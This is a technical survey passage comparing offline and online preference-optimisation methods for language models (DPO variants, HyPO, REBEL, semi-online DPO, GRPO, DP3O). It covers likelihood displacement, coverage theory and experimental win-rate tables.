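Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the implied reward of every training answer. A penalty steers the offsets towards changes in reward that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged, so they can account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 32.6% with DPOP and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself, the scores were 46.6%, 48.3% and 52.0% respectively. These results don't establish that misspecification caused DPO's lower accuracy.

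### When displacement is harmless, and how to reduce it

A fall in the chosen answer's probability can be correct. Suppose the data for the three-answer prompt contain B and C, with B chosen. The optimal policy lowers both, B from 0.3 to 0.173 and C from 0.2 to 0.042, because A is better than either. A perfectly trained model would therefore show likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. Displacement is riskier where few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning.

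A common fix is to add a fine-tuning term to the loss that rewards a high probability for the chosen answer. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop in refusal rates. But the term is only appropriate when the chosen answer should become more probable, and for the pair B and C it would push the model away from the optimum. It also can't raise an answer's probability beyond what the model's parameters allow. In the one-parameter model above, A's probability can't exceed 0.503, so the added term can only stop the decline by giving up most of the margin.

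Filtering the data raised refusal rates more than the added term did. Razin and colleagues ran DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell when they kept more. Training on a separate set of human-labelled answers from varied models also avoided the problem. A developer who has to discard at least 85% of a dataset may do better to start by collecting pairs whose answers differ more.

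Other fixes change the penalty implied by the loss. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) argues that a simplified penalty leaves the probabilities undetermined. It restores an approximation of the full penalty, which also covers answers outside the data. Pipano and colleagues' method, SquaredPO, divides β by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability under the reference model. If a chosen answer's probability halves, its β doubles, which strengthens the pull back towards the reference.

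They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a dataset of preferred and rejected summaries of Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the results with the starting model's summaries.

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three. Under SquaredPO, only 4.21% did, though chosen summaries still became less likely on average. SquaredPO prevented the deterioration, but its 51% win rate is barely better than no training. The researchers used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for their own loss.

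All these methods still learn from the difference between two answers, which can stay the same while both answers' log-ratios rise or fall together. Offline pointwise methods try to prevent this for the answers in the data by giving each answer's log-ratio its own target.

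## Why fresh samples from the model help

In the last section's example, training on A and B alone could leave the policy writing C, the worst answer, half the time. The loss was zero because no pair in the dataset contained C. If a method samples from the policy instead, with probabilities of 0.408 for A, 0.090 for B and 0.502 for C, a group of four samples includes C 94% of the time. C's reward of −1 is far below the policy's average reward of −0.09, so PPO and GRPO make C less likely.

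The KL penalty strengthens the correction. At β = 1, subtracting each answer's log-ratio from its reward gives 1.20 for A, 1.20 for B and −1.92 for C. A and B have equal values because training on the pair has already given the policy the right ratio between them. Only C's value differs, and one scored sample of C is enough to show this.

As a bad answer gains probability, the policy generates it more often, so training lowers its probability sooner. This correction comes from training on the policy's own samples, and it works with preference pairs as well as pointwise scores. Online DPO would also sample A and C, label A as better and lower the probability of C.

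Sampling during training requires a scorer that recognises C as a bad answer, since a reward model that overrated C would make the drift worse. A fixed dataset could also prevent the drift if it contained pairs of A and C. Sampling is therefore valuable to the extent that developers can't predict which bad answers the policy will drift towards. If offline training on every answer from an online run worked just as well, that would be evidence against this explanation.

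### What the dataset has to cover

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) asked what a preference dataset must contain for a method to guarantee a good policy. They assumed that the pairs come from the reference policy and that the learned rewards are accurate on average for answers from that policy.

DPO then needs *global coverage*, which means that, for some number K, no policy in the class being searched makes any answer more than K times as likely as the reference policy does. If ε is the mean squared error of DPO's implied rewards, DPO's policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant multiple of K√ε. K matters because ε is an average over the reference policy's answers. If the trained policy writes an answer a thousand times as often as the reference policy does, ε can greatly understate the effect of an error on that answer.

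This guarantee is too weak to be useful if the policy can be any distribution over texts. There are 10^500 texts of 100 tokens, so the reference must give at least one of them a probability of 10^−500 or less. A policy could write that text every time, so K would be at least 10^500. Real training can't reach every distribution, but nobody knows how much smaller K is in practice.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail without global coverage, using a prompt with three possible answers, of which the reference policy generates only two. Suppose it generates each of those two half the time, both have a reward of 0, and β = 1. The best policy is then the reference. If DPO makes both log-ratios too low by 0.1, the two answers get 45.2% each and the third gets the remaining 9.5%. The KL divergence is infinite because the reference never generates the third answer. A real language model gives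 every text some probability, but even if the reference gave the third answer a probability of e^−200, the divergence would be about 19.

Online RLHF needs only *local coverage*, which limits the same ratio for policies close to the reference. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the policy that maximises the objective has a KL divergence from the reference of at most 2R/β. The penalty, β times the KL divergence, is zero at the reference, and moving away can raise the reward by at most 2R. A policy with a penalty above 2R would therefore have a lower objective value than the reference. For scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 20.

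Even local coverage can be hard to satisfy. Song and colleagues calculate that if a policy is within a KL divergence of 20 from the reference and writes an answer half the time, it could be up to e^40 times as likely as the reference to write that answer. They therefore have to assume that this ratio is reasonably small for nearby policies.

The KL divergence is an average over the current policy's answers, so limiting it depends on sampling from that policy. DPO's loss uses log-ratios only for answers in the dataset. In the example with C, the log-ratios of A and B don't show that C has become 2.5 times as likely. When C is sampled, its log-ratio is +0.92, and the KL penalty pushes its probability down even without a reward.

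Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which trains on a fixed set of pairs with the DPO loss but also samples answers from the current policy to compute a KL penalty. These samples need no new preference labels. They tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
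| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO had no reward model and no new labels, so the gain must come from the penalty on fresh samples. But Song and colleagues report that HyPO's win rate was still lower than PPO's, which suggests that poor control of the KL divergence was not the whole problem.

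The theory also assumes a limit on the reward model's scores but not on the rewards implied by DPO's policy. Song and colleagues accept that RLHF would fail in the same three-answer example if the reward model gave the third answer an unlimited score. They defend the assumption by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas DPO has no equivalent step.

Training can sometimes change the probability of answers outside the data. Song and colleagues give an example with three answers, where the middle one's features are exactly halfway between those of the other two. Suppose all three start with equal probability and raters prefer the middle answer to the first. Training on that preference also raises the probability of the third answer, because its features lie further in the same direction. When the third answer reaches 67%, the first has dropped to 9% and the middle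 one to 24%. This is an improvement if the third answer is the best and a serious error if it is the worst, and the dataset can't show which because it doesn't include the third answer.

### Tang and colleagues' five hypotheses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, asked why sampling from the model helps when the reward signal comes from the same preference pairs that an offline method could use directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the benefit of sampling is clear because each new attempt receives a true reward.

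A "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters replaced human raters and relabelled four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and users' comparisons of chatbots in Chatbot Arena. Offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. Online runs first trained a separate "proxy" preference model of the same size on those pairs, then used it to label pairs of answers from the current policy. Both used the IPO loss, so they differed in where the answers and labels came from.

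The golden model compared each policy's answers with those of a strong baseline on 2,048 prompts. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training. Its best win rate was also higher on all four datasets, although the researchers tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs. The gap was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. The researchers then tested five explanations for the gap.

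The first was *coverage*, loosely meaning that online training uses more varied answers. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run of 4,000 steps with 32 pairs each. Training a new policy on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run, because it makes the same updates from the same starting point. If the pairs are put in random order, the only difference is that they no longer come from the policy being updated.

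Training on the samples in random order gave results little better than those of ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where they came close to the online results. Shuffling the samples slightly did no harm, so they don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

This is strong evidence that variety alone isn't enough, but weaker evidence against Song and colleagues' theory, which concerns the answers that the offline policy learns to generate. A policy trained on shuffled data changes differently from the online policy during training, and can become more likely to generate answers that the online policy never produced.

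The second hypothesis was that offline methods suffer from *low-quality data*. To test this, Tang and colleagues took the final policy of an online run, which had a very high win rate, sampled both answers in each pair from it, and used the golden model to label the pairs. Offline training on these better answers improved the starting model only slightly, and win rates stayed low.

Pairing an answer from the starting model with one from step 800 of the online run gave much better results than pairing answers from steps 800 and 4,000. The original datasets also did well, and their answers resembled the starting model's because the researchers had fine-tuned it on them. These results suggest that having at least one answer close to what the model already wrote mattered more than the quality of the answers or the contrast between them. The quality hypothesis could still hold for methods that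 imitate good answers, since this test used only a pairwise loss.

The third hypothesis was that online training benefits from a more accurate classifier. A DPO or IPO policy can rank two answers by their log-ratios, so its accuracy can be compared directly with a preference model's. The proxy preference models reached 70–90% accuracy on their training data, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. The proxies were also more accurate on answers from the online run, although their accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data.

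The proxy preference model was therefore the more accurate classifier, though the comparison isn't entirely fair, because it takes both answers as input together while the policy scores each one separately. Its higher accuracy didn't explain the gap in answer quality. Among offline policies, accuracy had little correlation with win rate, and the online policies produced better answers despite ranking fewer than half of the original pairs correctly. Likelihood displacement may be one reason. The chosen answers lost probability in every kind of run, most of all in the offline ones.

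The fourth hypothesis was that offline training does worse because of the *contrastive loss*. Tang and colleagues replaced this loss with Best-of-2, which fine-tunes the policy on the better answer in each pair. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets they tested. On Chatbot Arena data, offline training did about as well, and slightly better at high KL divergences.

With Best-of-2, however, which only raises the probability of good answers, training on the shuffled online data matched online training, so the order of the data mattered much less than under IPO. A plausible reason is that lowering the probability of an answer the policy no longer generates frees little probability directly but can still shift the probabilities of other answers through the shared parameters. Tang and colleagues didn't test this mechanism, but if it is right, chosen answers should lose more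 probability when the rejected answers in the shuffled data come from policies further from the current one.

The last hypothesis was that larger policies would close the gap between offline and online training. The researchers trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters and kept the proxy model at its original size. That gap shrank slowly, while the one between shuffled online data and true online training shrank much faster on two of three tasks, so coverage may explain more of the difference in large models. Even the largest policy was small by current standards, so the experiments can't show whether the remaining gap would disappear with larger models.

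Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling is essential. Their tests rule out several simple explanations for why it helps, but the evidence that it is needed is clearer than the evidence for why.

### Are answers easier to judge than to write?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that on-policy sampling can't be the full explanation. A reward model trained on a set of preferences contains no information about those preferences beyond what is in the set, and using it to label new answers adds none. In principle, one could compute the best policy for the reward model without drawing any samples.

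This argument applies to learned rewards, but not to running a program against a test suite, which produces new information. The argument is also about information rather than computation. A reward model assigns a score to every possible answer, but sampling is a practical way to find out which of those scores matter for the current policy.

Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum. This holds no matter how little the data cover. Song and colleagues' result is consistent with this because they assume bounded rewards for RLHF and unbounded ones for DPO, so the two methods choose from different sets of rewards.

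Their experiments still found a gap between online and offline training. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used the DPO loss for every policy. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same human preferences. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries of each post from the starting policy, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o preferred the online models' summaries, and their advantage over offline DPO stayed at roughly 10–12 percentage points as the researchers varied the amount of preference data.

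Each of these online runs used one batch of answers from the starting policy, so the gain couldn't come from continual correction during training. The best and worst of 25 summaries also differ more than the two summaries in a typical human comparison. When the researchers instead built the preference dataset from the starting model's own summaries, labeled by GPT-4o, one round of online training on that model's samples only matched offline DPO. Training the finished DPO model on new samples of its own answers still improved it.

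Swamy and colleagues attribute the gap to problems in which judging an answer is simpler than writing one. They compare writing an answer to finding a route through a maze. Checking a route only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding one requires choosing the right direction at every junction. A language model faces the same difficulty at every token, because the best next token depends on how the rest of the answer could go. If simpler rules take fewer examples to learn, a reward model can learn the rule for judging from a limited dataset. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO has to learn the harder rule for writing directly from the pairs.

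Two results fit this account. Reward models much smaller than the policy selected the best of several summaries almost as well as reward models the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Standard reward models also predicted unseen preferences better than reward models built from a policy's token probabilities.

The hypothesis makes a prediction that could have failed. If judging is no easier than writing, online training should have no advantage. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

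- They cut the summaries to two words, so that writing one required almost no planning. An online round after offline DPO raised the win rate by only about one percentage point.
- They replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one written by a person. To judge by this measure, a model has to know the human summary, and a model that knows it can simply copy it. The online round brought no gain, although further offline training still raised the score slightly.

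Both predictions were correct, but other explanations also fit the results. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a dataset covers them better and the policy has fewer other outputs to drift toward. With ROUGE-L, a reward model that can't predict the human summary scores new answers inaccurately, so any explanation that relies on a useful reward model would also predict no gain from fresh samples.

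Swamy and colleagues also tested whether extra samples make the optimisation easier. Nearly tripling the data with new prompts barely changed the win rate, which is evidence against a benefit from quantity alone but doesn't show whether it matters how recent the samples are. Their experiments weaken the view that coverage fully explains the gap between online and offline training, because the gap remained when both versions used the same form of regularisation.

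Very large preference datasets would provide more decisive evidence, because the hypothesis implies that the gap should vanish once the data determine the right policy directly. The constant gap they found is compatible with this only if their full dataset was still far too small, as they suggest it was.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO's implicit reward with the explicit reward of a standard reward model. The implicit reward is β times the log-ratio, while a standard reward model computes its reward from its internal representation of the complete answer. Both kinds of model can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss, but earlier studies had found that implicit models rank new answers less accurately than explicit ones.

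Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to judge answers without learning to write good ones, so having to learn both is not the reason. The model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of 2β without increasing the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of e², about 7.4. If the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained policy could judge answers perfectly and still write a correct one only about seven times in a billion.

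An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, confirmed this. Finding such a route is generally much harder than checking one. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, the implicit model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. But the implicit model didn't generate a single valid route, even for the networks in its training data.

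This undermines part of Swamy and colleagues' account, which attributed the lower accuracy of implicit reward models to the difficulty of learning to write. The Hamiltonian models judged well without learning to write. The result leaves open whether the ease of judging explains why RLHF produces better answers than DPO. If anything, it shows why success at DPO's training task may not be enough, since a model can rank routes almost perfectly and still be unable to produce one. Razin and colleagues also distinguish between ranking answers well and producing good ones.

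Their explanation is that implicit models depend more on the exact words. Suppose training favours "Yes" over "No". "Sure" means much the same as "Yes", so an explicit model will probably represent it similarly and raise its reward too. In a policy, the two words share the available probability at the same position, so raising the probability of "Yes" can lower that of "Sure", which also lowers the implied reward of "Sure".

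In a controlled test, the researchers trained explicit and implicit models to prefer four statements of agreement to four of disagreement. Both ranked the original wording perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit models had learned nearly the opposite preference for the new wording.

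The results on real data were less extreme. The table gives average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on the general chat answers in UltraFeedback.

| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit models did better on mathematics and code, so explicit reward models don't generalise better in every respect. After training on mathematics instead, the two kinds were equally accurate on similar problems, but on a differently worded mathematics test the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%.

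New answers often express familiar ideas in new words, and an explicit reward model can score them more reliably than DPO's implicit rewards can. This could help to explain the benefit of fresh samples, because offline training never scores new answers and so never uses that ability.

But Razin and colleagues measured how accurately the models ranked answers and didn't train policies with the models' scores. Tang and colleagues found that a policy's accuracy was only weakly related to the quality of its answers, but they didn't vary the accuracy of the model that labels the samples. A direct test would train two policies online on the same samples, one with explicit rewards and one with implicit rewards. The explanation would fail if the two policies answered chat prompts equally well. If it is right, the advantage of explicit rewards should also shrink or reverse when a model trained on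 chat data is applied to mathematics and code.

### Answers the model never writes

Online training can reinforce only what the policy samples. Suppose a solution needs five unusual steps, and the policy takes each one 5% of the time once it has taken the steps before it. It will complete the solution about once in 3.2 million attempts, so PPO and GRPO are unlikely ever to sample it. Training on a fixed dataset that contains the solution can raise the probability of each step directly. If each rose to 50%, the policy would succeed about once in 32 attempts.

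According to Zhao and colleagues, training on outside answers can make new behaviour reachable, while on-policy training often improves behaviour the model can already reach. They treat this as a tendency rather than a rule, because stronger guidance during online training can also bring rare solutions within reach. The limit on ordinary online training would look less serious if such training regularly led to solutions that the starting model couldn't find in millions of attempts.

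Recent methods try to direct the sampling. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) study training in which the policy repeatedly generates new pairs of answers and receives preference labels for them. They argue that a policy may stop producing a kind of answer after a few unfavourable comparisons, even if some answers of that kind are excellent. Their method, DEPO, adds a bonus for answers unlike those in past comparisons.

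DEPO represents each pair by a vector ψ, derived from the language model's internal representations of the two answers. It summarises all past comparisons in a matrix V, which starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix and gains ψψᵀ after each comparison. The uncertainty about a pair is proportional to

√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, V starts as the identity matrix, and 99 past comparisons all point along the first dimension. A new pair along the first dimension has an uncertainty of 0.1, while one along the second has an uncertainty of 1.

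In the practical version, training adds this uncertainty to β times a sampled answer's log-ratio and maximises a sigmoid of the sum, alongside the DPO loss. This bonus has the strongest effect on answers that have become less likely under the policy than under the reference model. If β times the log-ratio is −2, the upward push is 0.197 with an uncertainty of 1 and 0.113 with an uncertainty of 0.1. At a log-ratio of zero, the more uncertain answer gets the smaller push. The bonus therefore mainly keeps training from making unfamiliar answers unlikely too early.

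Zhang and colleagues report that DEPO consistently beats strong baselines and needs fewer preference labels. Their theory assumes that the true reward is a linear function of the features and that sampling already reaches every direction in the feature space at some minimum rate. To save computation, the practical version applies the bonus only to answers that the policy has already sampled. The bonus can keep the policy producing a rare answer after it first appears, but something else has to produce that first example.

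## Head-to-head results, from offline to fully online training

The first large comparisons were between offline DPO and online PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, a 2024 study by Xu, Fu and colleagues, found that PPO did better on dialogue and code generation. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* also found PPO ahead, but better preference data improved the models more than switching algorithms did. Neither study's main comparison separates the effect of the loss from the effect of training on new answers generated by the model.

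The REBEL paper comes closer to separating the two causes because it includes iterative DPO, which applies the DPO loss to new answers from the policy. It trains Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and uses GPT-4 to compare their summaries with ones written by people. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs.

| Method | Training answers | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
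|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 24.9% | 28.2% |
| DPO | Fixed human preference pairs | 42.7% | 53.7% |
| Iterative DPO | New answers, ranked by a reward model | 47.2% | 63.1% |
| PPO | New answers, scored by a reward model | 51.7% | 67.4% |
| REBEL | New answers, scored by a reward model | 55.1% | 70.2% |

Moving from DPO to iterative DPO added 4.5 points for the smaller model and 9.4 for the larger one. The loss stayed the same, but the answers were new, and their labels came from a reward model instead of human judgements. Moving from iterative DPO to REBEL added another 7.9 and 7.1 points. Both methods used new answers and the same kind of reward model, so this gain came from the change in loss and from the size of the reward gaps, which the DPO loss does not use.

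REBEL's lead over PPO was only about three points. With 600 test posts, each win rate has a sampling error of nearly two points, and the REBEL paper calls the two methods comparable in its discussion of running time. At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL scored 78.1% and DPO 68.4%, while PPO scored 77.6% in another team's experiments.

When trained on the same pairs of best and worst answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the REBEL model scored 48.3% on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for answer length, compared with 44.9% for the DPO model. Without the correction, REBEL scored 41.8% and DPO 41.6%, and on Arena-Hard REBEL scored 34.5 and DPO 34.0. Two more rounds of training with new answers raised REBEL's uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 score to 48.1% but lowered its Arena-Hard score to 30.0. REBEL's advantage in the summarisation tests therefore doesn't carry over reliably to other tasks. In Sun and colleagues'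 offline comparison, REBEL's squared-error loss did worse than DPO.

### Changing only how old the answers are

In a cleaner experiment, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the DPO loss and varied how often they refreshed the model that generates the answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* describes copying the latest policy into this generator after every s updates. Training is fully online at s = 1, when the current policy writes every answer, and offline if the generator is never refreshed, so that the starting model writes them all. Settings in between are *semi-online*. Ordinary iterative DPO also refreshes the generator, but less often, usually generating new answers only after a pass through the whole dataset.

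All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the researchers trained separate models for two tasks.

In the mathematics task, a checker returned 1 if the final answer matched the known one and 0 if it didn't. The researchers took the problems from NuminaMath and removed proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems. For DPO, they paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one and skipped problems whose sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect. GRPO gets no reward signal from those problems either.

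The chat task used 1,000 real user requests from the WildChat dataset. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the answers. DPO learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each request, and GRPO used the scores themselves.

The researchers ran GRPO only at s = 1 because they knew of no proof that PPO's correction for answers from a slightly older version of the model also works for GRPO. The correction relies on a separate advantage for each token, whereas GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole answer.

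The table gives accuracy on math problems, averaged over 50 attempts at each. Math500 and AMC23 are sets of competition-style problems that the models didn't train on, and the NuminaMath column shows accuracy on held-out problems.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
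| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Every method with refreshed answers beat offline DPO, and the differences among those methods were small. The standard errors are about 1.2 to 1.6 points on Math500, 0.5 on NuminaMath and 5 on AMC23. They measure variation between attempts by a trained model and don't include variation between training runs.

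Refreshing the generator once every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update. With 64 problems per batch, the policy could train on up to 6,400 problems between refreshes. This result is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that slightly shuffled answers did no harm.

GPT-4 models judged the trained models' chat answers against those of a baseline. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates and Arena-Hard scores from two judges, GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o.

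| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

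The gap between offline and online DPO was much larger here than in mathematics. Online DPO scored higher than GRPO in three of the four columns, but GRPO had the best Arena-Hard score when GPT-4o was the judge. The drop in Arena-Hard score from refreshing every ten updates also differed between the two judges.

An interval of 100 updates between refreshes worked well in mathematics but was too unstable for chat. Because 32 updates covered the whole chat dataset, the policy would have gone through every request about three times before each refresh. The two tasks also used different settings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the kind of reward affects how old the answers can be.

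### How much of the gap comes from the data?

Lanchantin and colleagues' scores allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap between offline DPO and GRPO comes from the source of the answers and how much from the loss. Online DPO uses the same loss as offline DPO and the same source of answers as GRPO. Moving from offline to online DPO therefore changes the answers, and moving from online DPO to GRPO changes the loss. The table averages the two judges' scores for chat.

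| Test | From offline DPO to online DPO | From online DPO to GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Math500 | +5.0 | −0.6 |
| NuminaMath | +3.2 | −0.8 |
| AMC23 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| AlpacaEval | +26.7 | −5.8 |
| Arena-Hard | +17.0 | −0.6 |

By this estimate, essentially all of GRPO's advantage over offline DPO comes from training on fresh answers. Using scores and the GRPO loss brought no measurable gain in mathematics and, if anything, lowered the AlpacaEval score.

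The estimate covers the effect of the loss only on fresh answers, because the experiment had no offline run with a pointwise loss. Such a loss might help on old answers too. If so, changing the loss before switching to fresh answers would give a different estimate for the effect of each change.

In the mathematics comparison, the runs differed in their reference policy as well as their training answers. The offline run kept the reference fixed, while the semi-online and online runs updated it along with the generator, so the penalty allowed their policies to move further from the starting model. When the researchers kept the reference fixed during online training, the answers became extremely short and validation reward fell. All the methods kept their original reference in the chat runs, so this difference can't explain the larger gap there.

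Offline DPO achieved 56% of online DPO's improvement over the starting model on Math500 and about 38% on AlpacaEval. Its training answers came from the starting model, which is a favourable setup. A dataset written by other models would probably have produced a larger gap between offline and online DPO.

Several further changes to the loss in mathematics point the same way:

- An added term that raised the probability of the chosen answer brought no benefit. The researchers explain that chosen answers didn't lose much probability in these runs, so the term had little likelihood displacement to correct.
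- GroupDPO pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one and averages the DPO losses. It performed about as well as DPO with one random pair.
- Adding the GRPO loss to GroupDPO also made no substantial difference.

The number of answers per problem mattered more than these changes, though raising it from eight to twelve did not help. GRPO scored 55.7% on Math500 with four answers, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve. The gain from four to eight was four times the gap between GRPO and online DPO.

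All these results come from one model with 8 billion parameters. The chat gains could partly reflect Athene's bias toward longer answers, because answers grew longer during semi-online and online training. The researchers used a length-adjusted reward to choose which checkpoint to test, and AlpacaEval corrects for length, but neither step guarantees that the effect is removed.

### When the REBEL loss becomes a policy gradient

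Sun and colleagues ran a similar comparison with other losses and found a less clear split. Their RPO-sqloo loss, which is the REBEL loss when there are two answers, behaves differently when the answers are fresh. The gradient of this squared-error loss weights the gradient of each answer's log probability. Up to a constant factor, the weight is the answer's reward minus β times its log-ratio, minus the average of the same quantity over the other answers in the group.

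This is also the update of REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which is REINFORCE with the average reward of the other answers as the baseline. Suppose the policy still equals the reference, and two sampled answers have rewards of 1 and 0. RLOO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, and the REBEL loss pushes their log probabilities in the same directions with equal weight. On fresh answers, fitting the formula for the optimum and improving the policy by reinforcement can therefore be the same calculation. The two families differ in practice mainly when answers are old or when training makes several updates on each batch.

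The experiment used the same starting models, prompts and judge as the earlier test of whether score gaps help. Offline runs trained on four answers per prompt, written in advance by the starting model and scored by the judge. Online runs generated four new answers at each step. The table gives win rates over the starting model on new LMSYS prompts.

| Starting model and loss | Offline | Online, scores from the judge | Online, scores from a learned reward model |
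|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, RPO-bwd | 70.2% | 78.6% | 57.3% |
| 8B, RPO-sqloo | 60.1% | 77.9% | 57.3% |
| 70B, RPO-bwd | 77.1% | 85.7% | 52.9% |
| 70B, RPO-sqloo | 76.1% | 78.5% | 52.6% |

With the judge's scores, online training did better than offline training in every row, by 2.4 to 17.8 points. But the effect of the loss depended on the data and the size of the model. For the 8B model, the choice of loss changed the result by ten points offline and less than one online, as if fresh answers made up for a poor loss. For the 70B model, it changed the result by one point offline and seven online. The 70B figures come from single runs, and RLOO's training became unstable partway through at least one run, so the seven-point difference may reflect a failure of optimisation. Even so, it is a reason not to conclude from Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments that the loss never matters online.

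Repeating the process narrowed the gap between the offline and online versions. After each round, Sun and colleagues made the trained policy the new starting point and reference, and for the offline version they also used it to generate a new dataset. Both versions kept improving over three rounds, and the online version reached a 93.8% win rate on AlpacaEval prompts. Offline training with regular new datasets is close to semi-online training, so Lanchantin and colleagues' results would predict a shrinking gap.

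The result reverses in the last column, where the online method had no access to the judge and used a reward model trained on the offline preference pairs instead. Online training barely improved on the starting model and did much worse than offline training. During these runs, the reward model's scores kept rising while the judge's scores fell.

This column holds the available information constant, whereas online training with the judge's scores receives new judgements from the same model that later evaluates the answers. A developer with only a set of human comparisons is in the first situation, and a developer with a test suite is in the second. Tang and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues also held the preference data constant but found that online training helped. The quality of the learned reward model is a likely reason for the disagreement, and Sun and colleagues leave better ways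 of training it to future work.

### Getting part of the benefit without new answers

If part of the benefit of online training comes from a good reward model, an offline method should benefit from one too. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) tested this by training an explicit reward model on a fixed set of preferences and using its predictions to relabel the same pairs.

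The DP3O method replaces the label "first is better" with a target probability, which is a weighted average of the original label, counted as 1, and the reward model's predicted probability. If the reward model predicts 70% and the two have equal weight, the target is 85%. The DPO margin then has a finite target of log(0.85/0.15), about 1.73.

The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B and dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. A larger "gold" reward model supplied the preferences and scored the results. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each using a third of the prompts. In every round, the current policy generated eight answers per prompt, and an explicit reward model trained on the original preferences selected the best and worst.

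The table gives the average of two win rates, one against the starting model's answers and one against the chosen answers in the dataset. The last column is the average gain in gold reward over the starting model.

| Method | Generates new answers | Average win rate | Reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 63.3% | 1.22 |
| Squared-error distillation (d-DPO) | No | 64.6% | 1.33 |
| DP3O | No | 68.0% | 1.39 |
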